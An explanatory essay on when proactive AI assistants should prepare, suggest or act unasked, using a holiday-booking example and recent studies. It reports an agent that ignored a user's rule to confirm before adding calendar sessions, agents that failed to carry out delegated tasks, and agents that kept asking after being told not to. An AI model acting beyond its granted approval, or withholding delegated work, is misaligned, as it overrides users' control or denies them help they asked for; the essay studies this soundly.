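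Empowerment is the constraint most relevant to the June week. The assistant is unsure what Anna wants, so it should keep her options open. A refundable booking does that in one sense, because it secures a flat that might have gone to someone else and she can still cancel and go to the mountains. But if the booking affects her as defaults often do, she will be less likely to consider the mountains at all. Whether the assistant has widened or narrowed her options depends on whether we count what she is free to do or what she is likely to consider.

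Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch. They leave open how to represent preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use, and they have not tested the constraints on a working assistant. They also argue that the requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence. A tool that Anna uses once to buy a train ticket would need few of these constraints, but an assistant that plans her summers for ten years would need much stronger guarantees.

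## When to prepare, suggest or act

Anna's assistant could have done something about June without booking anything. It could have researched holidays in case she asked, or sent her a flat to consider. How far an assistant goes unasked is its intervention depth. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, distinguish three levels, which would look like this in Anna's case:

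| Depth | What the assistant does | What happens if Anna does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Compares holidays and saves the results without showing her | She has no booking and has seen no options |
| Suggest | Sends her a seaside flat to approve | She has no booking but has seen the flat |
| Execute | Books the flat and tells her | She goes to the sea |

Preparing leaves Anna's choice open, provided the assistant researches more than the option it predicts she will prefer. If it has researched only seaside flats by the time she asks, a seaside holiday is already easier to choose than the alternatives. Suggesting leaves the decision to her, but she sees a prediction of her taste before she has thought about the week. Acting gives her a new default, although she can still cancel. An open question, such as whether she has plans for June, interrupts her as much as a suggestion does but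 reveals no prediction.

### Horvitz's rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out when software should act without being asked. Its example, Microsoft's LookOut, read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check.

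The rule compares the expected value of each option. For acting, this is:

value of acting = p × value of a right act + (1 − p) × value of a wrong act

Here p is the probability that the user wants the action. Asking the user and doing nothing each have their own value, and the software should choose the option with the highest value.

Suppose booking the right holiday is worth 5 to Anna. Booking the wrong one costs her 20, because she may notice too late to find anything else. Asking is worth 4, since she gets the right holiday but has to answer a message. The assistant should then book without asking only if:

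5p − 20(1 − p) > 4, so 25p > 24 and p > 0.96

If a right booking gains 5 and a wrong one loses 20, an 80 per cent chance that Anna would choose the sea makes booking worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0, no better than doing nothing. In the earlier calculation, 73 per cent was enough to justify booking, because a wrong booking lost only as much as a right one gained and asking risked losing the flat. The answer depends heavily on these values, and LookOut let users set them or choose the thresholds directly.

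Asking can also be a mistake. LookOut's question about scheduling was a nuisance to someone with no meeting to arrange. Suppose a question is worth 4 to a user who wants the service and −1 to one who doesn't, with the values of acting unchanged. The software should then stay silent when the probability that the user wants the service is below 20 per cent, ask between 20 and 95 per cent, and act above that. Horvitz adds that these thresholds should change with the situation, because an unwanted act does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. Recent systems use similar rules. *PRISM* (2026), for example, sets its threshold by the relative harm of false alarms and missed chances to help, and reasons for longer only when a case is close to the threshold.

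### When asking helps a preference form

Horvitz's rule treats a question as a way to find out what the user wants. If Anna has no preference about June, a question might also get her to form one. Call the value of this v. The assistant should now book without asking only if:

5p − 20(1 − p) > 4 + v, so p > 0.96 + v/25

If v is 0.5, the assistant needs to be 98 per cent sure. If v is more than 1, no accuracy is enough, because asking is worth more than 5 and even a booking that is certain to be right is worth only 5.

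For the television refund, v is probably close to zero. For someone who hates planning holidays, v may be negative, and if it is −2, the threshold falls to 88 per cent. v also depends on the question, because asking Anna to approve a flat gives her less to think about than asking her to compare a flat with a cabin.

Researchers could try to estimate v by asking people what they would give up to be consulted. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) uses a similar quantity, the amount of reward a user would give up to avoid a unit of demand on their attention, for the opposite purpose. But the prices people put on unfamiliar things can be arbitrary, as the experiments with unpleasant noises suggested, and few people have ever put a price on making up their own mind.

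An experiment would be more convincing. Health apps already learn when to intervene by varying the timing at random and measuring a validated short-term outcome, as Tao An explains in *When Should the Agent Speak?*. With users' permission, an assistant could likewise choose at random whether to ask about a free week or book a holiday for it. But researchers have not validated a comparable outcome for general-purpose assistants. Satisfaction with the holiday would not be a suitable measure, because the booking itself can produce it. Researchers could instead test whether people who had to choose are later more consistent when the options are reordered. Even then, someone would have to decide how much a steadier preference matters compared with a wrong booking.

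### The cost of too many questions

If v were large and questions cost nothing, an assistant should ask about everything. But interruptions in the middle of a task can make people slower, more error-prone and more anxious than interruptions at a natural break, according to research cited in *When2Talk* (2026), a study of in-car assistants. To limit this, *Ask Less, Ask Better* gives an agent an interruption budget:

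utility = reward − λ × attention cost, with at most N questions

The weight λ reflects how much the user minds demands on their attention. If Anna's assistant could ask only five questions a month, it would have to save them for decisions like the holiday and stop asking about her usual coffee. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) suggests estimating how disruptive an interruption would be from signs such as how long the user has been idle and how many recent suggestions they have dismissed.

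Frequent questions may also reduce v itself. Someone who gets twenty approval requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them. Answering would then not lead them to form a preference, and the assistant would learn almost nothing from the answers.

### Agents that choose the wrong depth

Users differ in how much they want to decide for themselves, so an assistant has to work out whether to prepare, suggest or act for each person and task. Oh and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with Proactivity-Gym, a set of ten scenarios lasting 7 to 10 simulated days each. It has a simulated clock, and its tools and simulated users respond to what the agent does.

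In one scenario, a user called Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. A good agent discovers that the monitor also needs a £10 cable and plans the whole purchase. What it should do next depends on what Jordan wants to approve, which differs across three versions of the scenario. In the first, Jordan wants to approve even saving the plan to a connected collection. In the second, Jordan wants to approve only the purchase. In the third, the agent may spend the £160 without asking.

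Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of nine language models and three programs that give a model tools and memory, running each combination 90 times. The best model, Claude Opus 5, chose the depth that the user wanted in 52.4 per cent of tasks, and the others did so in 39 to 51 per cent. Agents that did better work were only slightly better at judging depth (a correlation of 0.34). When GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned for longer, the quality score for its work rose from 50.0 to 58.9 out of 100, but its choice of depth barely improved.

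The agents did too little as well as too much. When a user had delegated an act, they failed to make a valid attempt at it 77 per cent of the time, though some of these failures probably reflect incompetence rather than caution. The main tests used models with reasoning turned off, and newer models may do better.

Oh and colleagues also had 30 students and professionals read logs of agents at work and imagine being the user. In one log, the user of a language-learning agent tells it to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. The agent asks first on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session without asking and then reports it. The session fits the user's calendar and covers the right material.

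When an agent switched from the right depth to the wrong one, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale, even though the work was correct. When the agent switched back, trust rose by only 1.27 points. In a sequence of right, wrong and right again, trust started at 4.43 and recovered to 3.43, although participants thought the agent had handled the last task appropriately.

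Participants objected more to an agent acting without required approval than to one asking for approval unnecessarily. In 68 per cent of choices where the user had required approval, participants preferred an agent that asked first but left out a detail to one that did complete work without asking. When the user had delegated the task, 85 per cent of choices favoured complete work from an agent that asked unnecessarily over incomplete work from one that went ahead. But one participant stopped trusting an agent that kept asking for approval after the user had told it not to.

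The users in these logs had given explicit instructions, so the study mainly shows that people dislike an agent that ignores instructions, even when no harm results. Anna's assistant, by contrast, stayed within its permission. The participants only read about the agents, and the study did not measure whether an agent's actions changed what anyone wanted.

Developers who use language models as judges could easily overlook the problem. The judges in Proactivity-Gym gave high trust ratings to agents that did good work, largely regardless of whether the agents had chosen the right depth.

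### Users who are still learning what they want

A question can help Anna form a preference only if she knows enough to answer it. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, criticise AI agents for assuming that users already know what they want and only need someone to ask. In their alternative model, CoPref, users start with preferences about a few features of a product and form others during the conversation. What they need from the agent depends on the feature:

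- **A question** is enough for a feature people can already judge, such as price.
- **Examples** help when people recognise what they like only once they see it, such as the style of a room.
- **An explanation** is necessary when people lack the relevant knowledge, such as how cold June evenings get at high altitude.

Saracay and colleagues tested these ideas with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All of them asked for help with at least one feature, but which features varied from person to person. They stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent after an explanation. The study counted any written answer as a preference, so these figures may include preferences that people made up to fill in the form.

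The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark in which agents help simulated users choose clothes, films or books. Each user has a target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. The agent talks to the user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the user picks the target.

None of the five models tested succeeded more than 56 per cent of the time in any category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3 per cent when it received all of the user's preferences at the start, but 27.6 per cent when it had to help the user develop them. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but they didn't volunteer explanations of technical features. Giving two of the models the user's past ratings didn't help, so Anna's receipts may not help her assistant much with an unfamiliar choice. Newer models have since been released and may score higher.

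Although Saracay and colleagues describe preferences as constructed, their simulated users have a target from the start, and those users' preferences never change once formed. This design is closer to Plott's idea that people discover what they want. CoShop can therefore show whether an agent helps a user reach the target, but not whether the agent's examples would lead a real person to want something else.

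### Fantasia interactions

An assistant can also take over too early even when the user has asked for something. *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone et al., 2026) calls these cases Fantasia interactions, after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and falls asleep while it floods the room. The system treats an early, vague request as a full account of what the user wants, and makes decisions that the user hasn't reached yet. For instance, someone who is still working out an argument asks for a draft essay, receives a polished one, and edits that instead of developing their own argument. An anticipatory assistant knows even less about what the user wants, because the user hasn't made a request.

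Training a system to work with its user does not necessarily solve this. Jo and colleagues tried two such systems on a few realistic scenarios. CollabLLM often produced finished work before the user had made the important decisions, while Star-Gate tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help. These informal comparisons illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. Jo and colleagues want systems to judge how far the user's thinking has progressed, then help explore ideas early and carry them out later.

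They also propose a measure of premature execution:

sum over all steps of e × (1 − c) × B

Here e is how firmly the system committed at that step, c is how clear the user was about what they wanted, and B is how much the user had to revise afterwards. The measure would detect an essay that the writer had to take apart. But if Anna keeps the flat and revises nothing, B is zero, so the measure is too, even if the booking stopped her from forming a preference. Another of their measures compares the user's final result with the system's early suggestions. It would be high if the suggestions had swayed the user or had been exactly right. Telling these cases apart would require a comparison with people who received no suggestions.

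Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, tried a less forceful approach with 16 employees of a large software company. For a week, participants wrote in an editor with AI "partners" whose roles and timing they could set, such as one that looked for missing evidence when they paused. A partner first appeared beside the text as a small tag that faded after 15 seconds. If the writer clicked the tag, the partner offered a suggestion phrased as a question. The writer could then ask the partner to edit the text, and could undo its changes.

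Of 1,100 interventions, writers ignored 58 per cent, read 20 per cent without asking for an edit, and asked the AI to edit in 22 per cent. They kept 84 per cent of those edits. Several said questions left them feeling in control. Writers were more hesitant to let the AI write when a partner's role was to challenge their thinking. One argued that the editing button shouldn't always be available, because people might click it every time and limit their own creativity.

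Questions did not help everyone. One participant complained that a partner had to tell her what was missing, because she hadn't known about it. CoPref calls for an explanation in this situation. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the writers' ideas were more their own than with ordinary autocomplete. A developer also can't treat an ignored tag as a rejected suggestion, because the writer never saw the suggestion.

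### Reversible and delayed acts

Making an act reversible reduces the harm of a wrong guess. If Anna can easily cancel the flat and find another holiday, a wrong booking might be worth −2 to her instead of −20. If asking is again worth 4, the assistant should book without asking when 5p − 2(1 − p) > 4, which requires a probability above about 86 per cent. Under Horvitz's rule, reversibility therefore more often justifies acting without asking.

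That is sensible for mistakes Anna will notice, such as the wrong dates. It protects her much less if she has no preference yet, because she has no particular reason to cancel. In *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding*, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) draw on workplace research that supports taking initiative when people can still correct missteps. They also warn that acting early can remove the evidence that a system has misunderstood someone. Once the flat is in her calendar, Anna may never search for mountain cabins, which would have shown the assistant its mistake.

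Reversibility does not fully protect trust either. The user in the language-learning log could delete the session at any time, yet participants still lost trust in agents that acted at the wrong depth. Oh and colleagues did not compare this with an action the user couldn't undo, so reversibility may have reduced the loss of trust.

Delaying an act gives the user time to think. The assistant could tell Anna about the flat and book it in three days unless she objects. This would make it easier for her to form a preference first, but the assistant would still book by default, and her silence would be poor evidence that she wants the flat. The flat might also go to someone else during those three days.

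Oh and colleagues tested a different kind of delay, with an agent that saves background work until the user is inactive. Participants accepted this help 98 per cent of the time, even if it needed correcting the next morning, compared with 27 per cent for correct help that competed with what they were doing. This supports preparing material overnight, but it doesn't show whether a three-day wait would lead Anna to consider the mountains. A delay could do more for her preference if the assistant withheld its prediction and waited to see whether she made her own plans.

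### Showing alternatives and asking first

If the assistant shows Anna both a cabin and the flat by the sea, she is less likely to choose the sea just because she saw no other option. Her choice between the two is also better evidence of what she prefers than her approval of a single flat.

CoShop offers some support for this, although only with simulated users. When Saracay and colleagues replaced an agent's descriptions of its examples with complete descriptions, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent. The benchmark could not test whether the alternatives influence a real user's taste. The assistant also still decides which alternatives to show, so it could make the flat look better by pairing it with an unappealing cabin.

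Asking Anna what she wants before showing her a prediction addresses anchoring most directly. False predictions shifted people's ratings in the experiments with television programmes. Biased writing suggestions changed people's attitudes even when people were warned, so withholding a prediction seems safer than showing it with a disclaimer. *Autonomy by design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) similarly warns that AI advice can shift people's values without their noticing, and recommends designs that support reflection.

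*Jarvis* (2026) provides some evidence on whether AI should ask permission before acting. Participants in group discussions found an AI agent less intrusive when it raised a hand and waited before speaking than when it spoke without waiting. They all tried the hand-raising version after the other one, so the difference may partly reflect their getting used to the agent. The ratings measure intrusiveness, so they don't show whether people's opinions stayed more independent.

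A more direct test would have the assistant record its predictions privately, then ask half of its users an open question about June. The other half would see the prediction before answering. If the second group's choices matched the predictions more often, the difference would estimate how much seeing a prediction influences people's choices.

Some people in the first group wouldn't know what to say, as CoPref suggests. The assistant could then show them several holidays in a random order and explain any unfamiliar differences, still without revealing which one it expected them to choose. This would take more of Anna's time than approving a flat, so it makes sense only for decisions she would want to think about.
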